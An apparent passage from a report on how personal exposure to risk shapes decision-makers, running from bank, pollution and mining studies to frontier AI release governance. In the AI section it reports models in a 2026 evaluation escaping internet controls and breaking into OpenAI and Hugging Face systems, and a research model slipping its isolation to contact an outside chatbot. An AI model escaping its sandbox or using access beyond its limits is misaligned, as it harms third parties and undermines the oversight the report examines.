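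The study's main weakness is that the two groups of presidents differed in more than their wedding dates. Those who married after a law were about ten years younger, and 45% of them had remarried, compared with 11% of the others. Men who remarry may be bolder to begin with. The results hold after adjusting for the president's age, his age at first marriage and the county, but nobody can adjust for temperament. Comparing the same bank under different presidents is more convincing, but there were only 142 changes of president before the panic, and the effect on borrowing in that comparison was smaller and less certain.

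Koudijs and colleagues also looked for benefits from the extra risk. Among about 1,000 manufacturing firms, those in counties with more protected bankers were no more likely to use steam power, a new technology that needed a large investment. Steam power use is only one measure of what riskier lending might achieve, but the result gives no sign that the public gained anything to offset the bank losses.

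The exposure in this study was financial and applied only to losses. Most modern schemes for giving managers a stake also give them a share of the gains. Koudijs and colleagues cite research on the 2008 crisis that found that banks whose managers owned more shares did worse and failed more often. Research on the crisis of 1893, when shareholders still had double liability, found the opposite. A modern bank share has limited liability, so in the threshold formula it can raise the manager's share of the gain by more than their share of the loss.

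### Companies that no longer had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution

A 1980 American law known as Superfund makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries that cannot pay that much. Before 1998, federal courts in some parts of the country made the parent company pay if it had been able to control the subsidiary, while courts elsewhere were more lenient. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled for the whole country that a parent was liable as the operator of a site only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

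The ruling reduced what parent companies could lose in the stricter regions and changed little in the others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in both kinds of region before and after the ruling, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the stricter regions increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the other regions.

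Akey and Appel found that efforts to prevent pollution by changing equipment or production methods fell by 15% to 17%, while output and employment did not change, so the increase in pollution did not come from higher production. The change was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. This fits Shavell's account of the judgment-proof problem, because a parent needs legal protection only when its subsidiary cannot pay. The increase in pollution also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rewarded swings in the share price, so these executives had more to gain from risk in addition to having less to fear from it.

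The result is reliable only if nothing else changed between the two kinds of region at the same time. Akey and Appel reduce this problem by comparing plants that had the same parent company and plants that used the same chemicals. But comparing plants with the same parent could mislead if a company moved its spending on pollution control from one region to another after the ruling, because the gap between its plants would then grow by more than its total pollution did.

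The ruling changed the company's legal and financial exposure. It did not put any executive in more or less physical danger, and the risk from the waste fell on people living near the plants. Still, the ruling affected what happened inside the plants, presumably through budgets and share prices. Shares in the companies with the most at stake rose by about 1% around the time the court heard the case. An effect of 5% to 9% means that most of the care these plants took did not depend on this threat to the parent company.

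### Plants near the chief executive's home town

Executives may also be careful for the sake of people they know. *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* compares plants owned by the same American company and finds that those near the chief executive's home town pollute about 30% less. An earlier draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, put the figure at 20%, based on a sample of 6,120 plants, 485 companies and 680 chief executives between 1992 and 2019.

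The home-town plants produced less waste and recycled more of it, although they were no smaller or less busy. The draft adjusts for each plant's industry, state and number of employees, so the result does not just reflect chief executives coming from cleaner places.

A company might still choose a Californian chief executive because regulators in California were already pressing it to clean up. The draft tests this with 155 companies that replaced their chief executive with someone from a different state. Plants in the new executive's home state became cleaner. Plants in the former executive's home state began to release about 50% more pollution, compared with similar plants of the same company. The increase is harder to attribute to the company's reasons for the change, since it is unlikely to have replaced its chief executive in order to pollute that state.

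Birthplaces were available for the chief executives of fewer than half the companies in the initial sample, and a birthplace is only a rough guide to someone's loyalties. The comparison also can't separate affection for a birthplace from other motives. Some executives may have been thinking of relatives who still lived there, or of what old neighbours would say about them, which is a form of reputational exposure. But few can have been protecting their own health.

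These results show that people can take care without being in danger themselves, which supports the earlier point that a little concern for others can substitute for a personal stake. But the concern went to some of the people at risk and not others. The draft calls this favouritism, partly because the gap between home-town plants and the rest was larger in badly governed companies and in those with poor environmental records.

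The response to a 2003 tax cut also suggests favouritism. The United States lowered the top tax rate on dividends to 15%, so executives who owned many shares could keep more of any profit their company paid out. At those executives' companies, home-town plants then became dirtier compared with the others. The executives seem to have been spending shareholders' money to protect places they cared about, and to have spent less when the money was worth more to them personally. Even so, the published version finds better health in places with more home-town plants. The draft finds that companies with more of their business in the chief executive's home state pollute less overall, so they were not simply moving the waste elsewhere.

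### Giving the people in danger a say

An alternative to exposing decision-makers to danger is to give power to the people who are already exposed. Coal miners face the risk of roof falls whether or not they belong to a union, but a union gives them some control over the danger. At mines organised by the United Mine Workers of America, a safety committee can carry out its own inspections, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, close a hazardous section of the mine.

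Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, analyzed data from 1993 to 2010 on 2,645 underground coal mines in the United States. After adjusting for size, age, productivity and mining method, she found that union mines had 29% to 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines, and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in 18 years, 75 of them in union mines.

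Other injuries, such as those from repeated strain, were over 25% more common in union mines. Morantz thinks this is mostly a difference in reporting. A miner without a union may not report a bad back for fear of losing the job. Deaths are hard for any company to hide, so if union mines had really been more dangerous, they should have had more deaths too.

The main threat to this estimate is that miners and owners decide which mines have unions. The estimate would understate the benefit if miners are keener to join a union where the work is dangerous, and overstate it if the owners who spend least on safety are also the best at keeping unions out. Comparing the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union would normally help, but only 6% of mines did either, and at least half of those also went through some upheaval at about the same time, such as a new owner or a collapse in production.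 Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no benefit from unions, although their data were poorer and strikes were common then.

A union also trains miners and puts pressure on regulators, so the power to close a section can't account for all of the benefit. But unlike the *Challenger* crew, the committees could look for the danger themselves and act on it.

### Choosing for others and profiting from their risk

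In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign who is exposed, which removes most of the problems above. But it is hard to know which real decisions an experiment resembles.

Suppose Anna has to choose between $10 for Ben and a coin toss that would give him $30 or nothing. If her own pay is the same either way, her decision shows how she chooses for other people. If she also gets $5 when Ben wins the toss and loses nothing when he doesn't, her decision shows whether she will profit from his risk. If Anna is selfish, the threshold formula doesn't determine her choice in the first experiment, because she has nothing to gain or lose. In the second, under the formula she would toss the coin however bad the odds were for Ben.

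Most of the research is on choosing for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's choices normally vary. A positive number means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Kind of decision | Difference | Result |
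|---|---|---|
| All decisions | +0.01 | No difference |
| Medical | −0.30 | Less risk for others |
| Relationships, such as asking someone out | +0.57 | More risk for others |
| Money, all studies | +0.04 | No clear difference |
| Money, when people could only lose | −0.26 | Less risk for others |

A difference of 0.3 is a real but small effect. If choices follow a bell curve, it means that about 62% of people choosing for someone else are more cautious than the average person choosing for themselves.

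Other reviews had broadly similar results. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) also found that people accept less medical risk for others, and that any average difference across all decisions is very small. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the Marginal Revolution blog post *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were 0.33 standard deviations more cautious for others when losses were possible, and no different when there were only gains. Experiments in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) suggest that people are also more cautious about others' physical safety than their own.

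One explanation for these differences is that people choose for others what society approves of. Many people admire a friend who encourages them to ask someone out, but few would admire a friend who gambled with their health. If this is right, an organisation's culture could lead its managers to take more risk or less, and at OceanGate it may have led them to take more.

Batteux and colleagues point out that the medical and relationship choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by being cautious. The money was often real, but the sums were small. Refusing to gamble with an imaginary patient's life is much easier than cancelling a launch that one's company has spent years preparing.

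People take more risks with other people's money when they can profit from it themselves. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) gave a large and varied sample of people incentives to take risks on behalf of others. Some had bonus contracts, and others were paid according to how they did compared with a rival. They responded to these incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders". An earlier version of the paper describes the response as strong compared with a group that had no incentives, though more altruistic people increased the risk less.

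Decision-makers seem to take more care when they have to answer for the result. Koudijs and colleagues cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which bank loan officers screened borrowers more carefully and made safer loans when they bore more of the losses. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, unless the experimenters held them accountable for their choices.

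The two kinds of experiment correspond to different people in the earlier cases. NASA's managers were mostly choosing for others when they decided how to bring the Starliner astronauts home, because they had little to gain personally from using Boeing's capsule. Boeing had a large contract at stake, so it was closer to someone who profits from another person's risk. A chief executive who holds a lot of company stock also profits from other people's risk, so the mild caution that people show when choosing for patients is a poor guide to what that executive will do.

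### How much carries over to a catastrophe

Both the statistical studies and the experiments find that people take more risk when someone else bears more of the loss. The statistical studies cover people with real power and real stakes but have imperfect comparison groups, while the experiments have better comparison groups but participants with little at stake. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because the two kinds of study have opposite weaknesses.

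However, most people in these studies would probably have made the same decision with or without exposure. Danger to a son changed roughly one vote in ten. That can reverse a close result in a legislature, and it could do the same on a divided board. A chief executive who decides alone would usually make the same decision either way.

People may respond less to a catastrophe that has never happened than to the dangers in these studies. Members of Congress read casualty lists, and bankers had seen other banks fail. People may also believe that a rare catastrophe is much less likely. A draft registrant's chance of dying in battle was about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the risk that NASA's managers estimated for a shuttle flight.

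The bankers' caution also depended on expecting to survive the failure. A president whose bank collapsed could expect to live for years without his money, and a parent company would still exist to be billed for the cleanup. Neither threat would matter in a catastrophe that killed the decision-maker.

This kind of comparison also cannot be repeated for a danger to everyone. Each statistical study of decision-makers relies on a group with less to lose, such as the members who had only daughters. No such group would exist in an extinction, and decision-makers would differ mainly in what they stood to gain. The most relevant evidence is therefore about gains: the bonus experiments, the polluting companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility, and the executives who did less for their home towns after a tax cut. All of it suggests that people expose others to more risk when they expect to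 profit. But these people could expect to survive a bad result, so the evidence does not show how much risk they would take if failure would kill them too.

Of these tests, the study of Congress is the closest to the decision to build a dangerous technology, because it involves death and the decision-maker's own family. It gives some reason to expect that people who believe a technology could kill their children will be more careful with it. But a member of Congress could vote no without giving up a fortune, and if enough members did so, their sons stayed at home. The head of a company who refuses to build a dangerous system may lose a great deal of money, and a rival may build it anyway.

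Giving the people exposed to a danger a say could in principle work even when the danger threatens everyone, because it does not depend on what the decision-maker fears. But billions of people cannot inspect an AI model for themselves the way a miner can walk to the coal face and see that the roof is cracking.

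## Company rules: who approves the release of a frontier AI model

People outside an AI company depend on someone inside it to find out what a new model can do and to hold it back if it is too dangerous. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published a *safety framework*, a policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But the companies still write the rules in these frameworks, including those on who approves a release.

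### OpenAI's three safety bodies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees leadership's decisions. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so by default Sam Altman or a delegate approves a release.

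In a comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, describes how OpenAI applied its rules to GPT-5 in 2025. Staff compiled their test results in a report for the advisory group, which concluded that the version called GPT-5-Thinking had reached the danger level that OpenAI calls High. OpenAI does not release a model at that level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, so its preparedness team wrote a second report, this one on the safeguards, which outside testers had tried to break. The advisory group oversaw both stages.

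Under OpenAI's published rules, a model release goes ahead unless the board committee objects. The committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", as the Future of Life Institute quotes the rules. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. This is right in the sense that the committee can overrule leadership, but leadership does not need its consent to release a model.

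The committee therefore has to learn of a problem in time. It is probably better placed to do so than OceanGate's board, whose information Stockton Rush controlled. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, joined it in September. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management. Directors like these can understand a test report, but they rely on employees to write it and send it to them.

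It is unclear who now writes those reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the advisory group could lose its main source of evidence without any change to the approval rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the advisory group. This would give a veto to people who study the danger more closely than most executives do. The group is unlikely to be too cautious, as a safety inspector might be, because its members are OpenAI leaders, who also benefit when the company does well. For the same reason, the veto might change less than the Institute hopes.

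OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework allows OpenAI to deploy a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for an acceptable level. The details of who accepts the risk are in the 2025 framework. OpenAI sends material changes to the 2026 document to the board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It has 30 days after a change to publish it, so it could release a model under a weaker rule before the public learns of the change.

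### Anthropic's two approvers and its Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model may go ahead. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. The Future of Life Institute counts this as oversight, although sharing the decision gives both bodies a chance to object without requiring their consent.

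Among the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail. The officer approves training and release decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy. This gives someone other than the chief executive real power over a release, but it also means that the person who checks whether Anthropic follows its rules helps make decisions under them. Anthropic had no standing committee like OpenAI's to advise or challenge the chief executive and the officer.

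They also influence how much testing a model gets. In 2025 Anthropic did not put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its full assessment, because it judged the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw that judgement.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the company's 2023 design, they hold a special class of share that lets them choose some of the directors, and eventually a majority. They can therefore change who supervises the chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop a particular model. They can also comment publicly, as the Trust does at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

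On 10 November 2026 Anthropic began marketing Class A common stock to investors before a stock-market listing, according to its *Announcements*. The trustees' right to choose directors belongs to the other class of share, so a listing need not change who approves a model. The new shareholders could still matter in the long run, because under the 2023 design a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Whether outside investors could ever form such a majority depends on how many votes their shares carry and on whether the listed company keeps that provision.

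Anthropic also changes its policy often. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions in ten weeks, ending with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to governance and review among the recent revisions, so some details of the 2025 procedure may have changed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticise version 3.0 for weakening an earlier commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind.

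### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind names several bodies without making clear which one decides. Under version 2.0 of its framework, from early 2025, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan. "Appropriate" bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, then review and approve the plan, which is not quite the same as approving the model's release. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

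Under Meta's July 2025 framework, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from a wider group when needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or stops it. Meta did not say who sits on that team.

The August 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's company, was vaguer still. It did not explain how the company decides whether to release a model, and it allowed the expected benefits of a release to outweigh a risk identified in testing. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision.

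| Company | Who advises | Who approves | Who else could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic | No standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust, indirectly, through the directors it chooses |
| Google DeepMind | Several councils | Councils approve response plans; the final approver of a release is unclear | Unclear |
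| Meta | Research and product teams | A leadership team with no published membership | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Executives make the first decision under even the clearest of these arrangements, which is normal for a company and similar to NASA, where managers decide on launches. So at OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, who has more to gain than most people from a successful model, can usually approve its release unless a director intervenes.

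### How outsiders score the rules

In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from older hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best rule that any of the twelve had on each point would have scored 54%. These are some of the results on who does what:

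| What the framework should contain | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of the twelve scored 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| A committee that advises on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |
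| A rule for deciding whether to go ahead | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere scored lowest, at 10% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |

The companies did best on rules for going ahead, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and much worse on naming the people responsible. So most had described the conditions for stopping a model, but few had said who was responsible for noticing when those conditions applied and insisting on stopping. The study also found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

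G42 has the best risk committee on paper, though few people would list the Abu Dhabi company among the leaders in AI safety. The company names four officers on the committee: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The researchers scored whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether anyone keeps it.

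The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in summer 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, because the Institute judges safety frameworks under the same four headings as the 2025 study: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. If those headings favour companies that write long policies, both assessments will too.

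### Decisions before release

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

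Anthropic's assessment of its own models also suggests that rules about releases are not enough. Its August *Risk Report* considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For most of the forms it examines, the company argues that its own use of a model is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than customers' use. Release matters more for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist cannot easily use a model that only employees can reach. Anthropic has separate review processes for internal deployment and for release, and the former takes place before a model is deployed internally.

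OpenAI now separates the steps more clearly than it used to. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in the nuclear industry. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, that burden fell instead on Thiokol's engineers, who opposed launching. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the September guidelines are closer to an aim than a binding rule.

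Stricter rules followed on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises them. A model passes through three stages:

1. In research, staff train and test it in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems.
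3. In external deployment, OpenAI offers it to the public or to other organisations.

A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI describes the move from research to internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model's actions then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. For the most capable models, outside testers also take part before a public release.

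The rules are less definite about who conducts these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. In July the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before employees began using a model widely. The November rules require this, but they don't give anyone outside leadership a vote on internal use. Customers and reporters are also less likely to notice a mistake during internal use.

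Someone must also be able to stop a model that is already running. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes a technical delay, but it doesn't reduce the time an operator spends deciding whether the problem is serious enough to interrupt an expensive training run.

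### Outsiders with some power

Since November, staff or researchers from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have worked inside OpenAI as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an on-site environment, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and conflict-of-interest rules. The assessors publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

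This is an improvement on 2025, when none of the twelve frameworks contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. It resembles INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, except that these assessors can publish what they find. They cannot stop a release, and can influence one only by persuading or embarrassing the company.

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level. It also agrees to put a committee of its board, or another suitable independent body, in charge of oversight. It must report its reasons for going ahead to the EU's AI Office and keep records for at least ten years. At OpenAI, the directors of the Irish subsidiary have the oversight role for European purposes.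 They seem unlikely to block a model that the parent company has already approved, but they now have legal duties of their own, which may make them ask more questions.

The US government has gone further than any other outsider in controlling the release of AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. The order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and lasted until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department used its export control powers, which Congress did not design for approving AI models. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

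An American official can veto a release, although no published company rule mentions this. Like a nuclear regulator, that official makes no money from the product. But officials have their own interests. The government may worry more about a foreign army using a model than about a danger to everyone, and it could want the model for itself.

### Who has no vote

Most employees at these companies, including most of the engineers who test the models, have no formal vote on a release, but they do have ways to object. At OpenAI, employees can read summaries of the advisory group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits, and can report a suspected breach of the rules. Any employee can also propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling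 Officer and the board.

AI engineers have much less power than unionised coal miners, because they cannot close anything down and can only tell somebody who might. Complaining may also feel risky. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI may have had other reasons for firing them, but if they are right about this, directors will hear fewer warnings.

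The public has no vote either, except indirectly through governments. Americans can at least vote for the government that suspended Fable 5. People in Kenya or Brazil would be exposed to the same catastrophe but have no comparable way to influence an American company. Hugging Face bore risk in July's evaluation without knowing it was taking part.

### What happened when companies held back

Written rules show who is allowed to stop a model. To find out whether anyone does, we have to look at actual delays, and 2026 provided several:

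| Date | What happened | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | An order from the US Commerce Department |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerous |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gains limited internet access |
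| Announced 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Concern that safety measures are not keeping up with development |

Only the first of these cases was an outside order. The others show that developers sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage, but there is little public information about who insisted. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's August statement that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". This could mean that Altman acted alone, that the advisory group won an argument, or that the board committee threatened to overrule everyone.

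Astra is the clearest example of the rules in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that early evidence suggested the model might reach Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, for cyberattack capability. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model rated Critical. It received the rating because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days, with stronger safeguards.

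This sequence has two possible explanations. The framework may have worked as intended, with OpenAI slowing down, adding safeguards and releasing the model once they were good enough. Or leadership may have already settled on a release and treated the rating as a list of tasks to finish first. The board committee could have stopped Astra's release but evidently did not. It may have examined the evidence and agreed, or had too little time or information to disagree. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网.

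Even a committee that never used its veto could be influential, because executives may avoid proposing anything it would reject. To tell whether executives fear the veto or ignore it, outsiders would need to see the advisory group's recommendations, including those that leadership turned down, but OpenAI does not routinely publish them.

The delays also show that companies can be more cautious than their written rules suggest. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Yet OpenAI paused on its own in August, and Anthropic did so in November. Both pauses were narrow. OpenAI's affected some training for two weeks, and Anthropic's covers general release, which does not by itself stop training or internal use.

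Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in an essay, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause came three weeks after the company had released its most capable models yet and 20 days after it had begun marketing its shares. A company that wants to impress investors has good reason to keep releasing models, which suggests the pause was more than a gesture, although calling one's models too powerful to release is also a form of advertising. The Financial Times had reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The policy may therefore have led to the pause. But if Amodei would have paused anyway, the decision is better evidence of his own judgment than of how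 the rules would bind his successor.

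## What people at frontier AI developers stand to lose and to gain

The executives who approve most releases, their staff, and people outside the company who had no vote would all lose different things depending on how badly a release went. This table lists the main losses for each group.

| Group | Extinction or permanent loss of control | A disaster that most people survive | Harms already seen |
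|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | Their lives, or any say over their future | Share values and careers; illness or injury, with better means of avoiding it than most | Lawsuits and bad publicity, though the company usually pays |
| Engineers and safety staff | The same | Jobs and share values; illness or injury, with good pay and medical care to protect them | Jobs and reputations after an incident |
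| Contract workers | The same | Their income; illness or injury, with little money to avoid it | Distress from sorting violent and sexual material |
| Users | The same | Illness or injury; services they depend on | Deaths and delusions that families blame on chatbots; private chats changing hands |
| The wider public | The same | Illness or injury, probably worst for the old and the poor | Fraud, blackmail and break-ins, even for people who use no AI |

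Only extinction, in the first column, would expose everyone to nearly equal bodily harm, though a child would lose more years of life than a chief executive. Permanent loss of control is harder to judge because people might survive it. But a founder's shares and authority would be worth something afterward only if property and rank still counted, and nobody at a developer can rely on that.

The second column covers disasters such as a pandemic or an attack on power stations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks of malicious use. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

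*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years if organisations took no new precautions. These are personal judgements, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, so the figures are not forecasts of mass death.

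The expert panel rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and developers and governments as the most responsible for prevention. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. The ratings support the idea that the people who make decisions and the people who bear the risks are different, but they reflect what experts expect rather than recorded injuries.

### Money, distance and shelters

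Money and space measurably reduce people's risk in a pandemic. After adjusting for age, the UK's Office for National Statistics recorded 128 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people in the most deprived tenth of English areas between March and May 2020, and 59 in the least deprived tenth. The New York Times found from phone data that about 5% of New Yorkers left the city that spring, while the richest blocks lost at least 40% of their residents. Power cuts can also put poorer people at greater risk. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that Hurricane Maria and its aftermath, including a long blackout, caused 2,975 extra deaths in Puerto Rico, and that the risk of death stayed high longest in the poorest municipalities.

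An executive might also get an earlier warning than most people if the company's monitoring showed someone using a model to make a weapon. But many AI executives live around San Francisco and travel a lot, so a pathogen that spread for weeks before anyone fell ill could reach them before it reached a remote farm. A farmer who grows food would also cope better than an executive without electricity.

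There is good evidence that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the frontier AI developer Meta, has an underground shelter at his estate in Hawaii. Wired reported in 2023 that planning documents for the estate included a shelter of about 5,000 square feet (460 square metres), which Zuckerberg later compared to a basement. The documents don't show why he wanted it, and hurricanes are reason enough to build a shelter in Hawaii.

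Sam Altman's own statements are the only evidence of his preparations for disaster. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. At a Wall Street Journal event in 2023, he said he had "structures" but no bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) cites colleagues' recollections that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of building a bunker before the company released AGI. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance".

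People who plan to wait out a disaster in a refuge may not be able to reach it. According to The New Yorker, Altman's backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. When Covid-19 arrived, New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel is a citizen, but an American guest like Altman would have needed an exemption.

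Even a poor shelter could affect a decision if its owner trusted it. The executive in the earlier example had a risk threshold of 50%. If that executive believed a bunker had halved their share of the loss, the threshold would rise to 67%, even if the belief was mistaken.

### Harms that outsiders have already suffered

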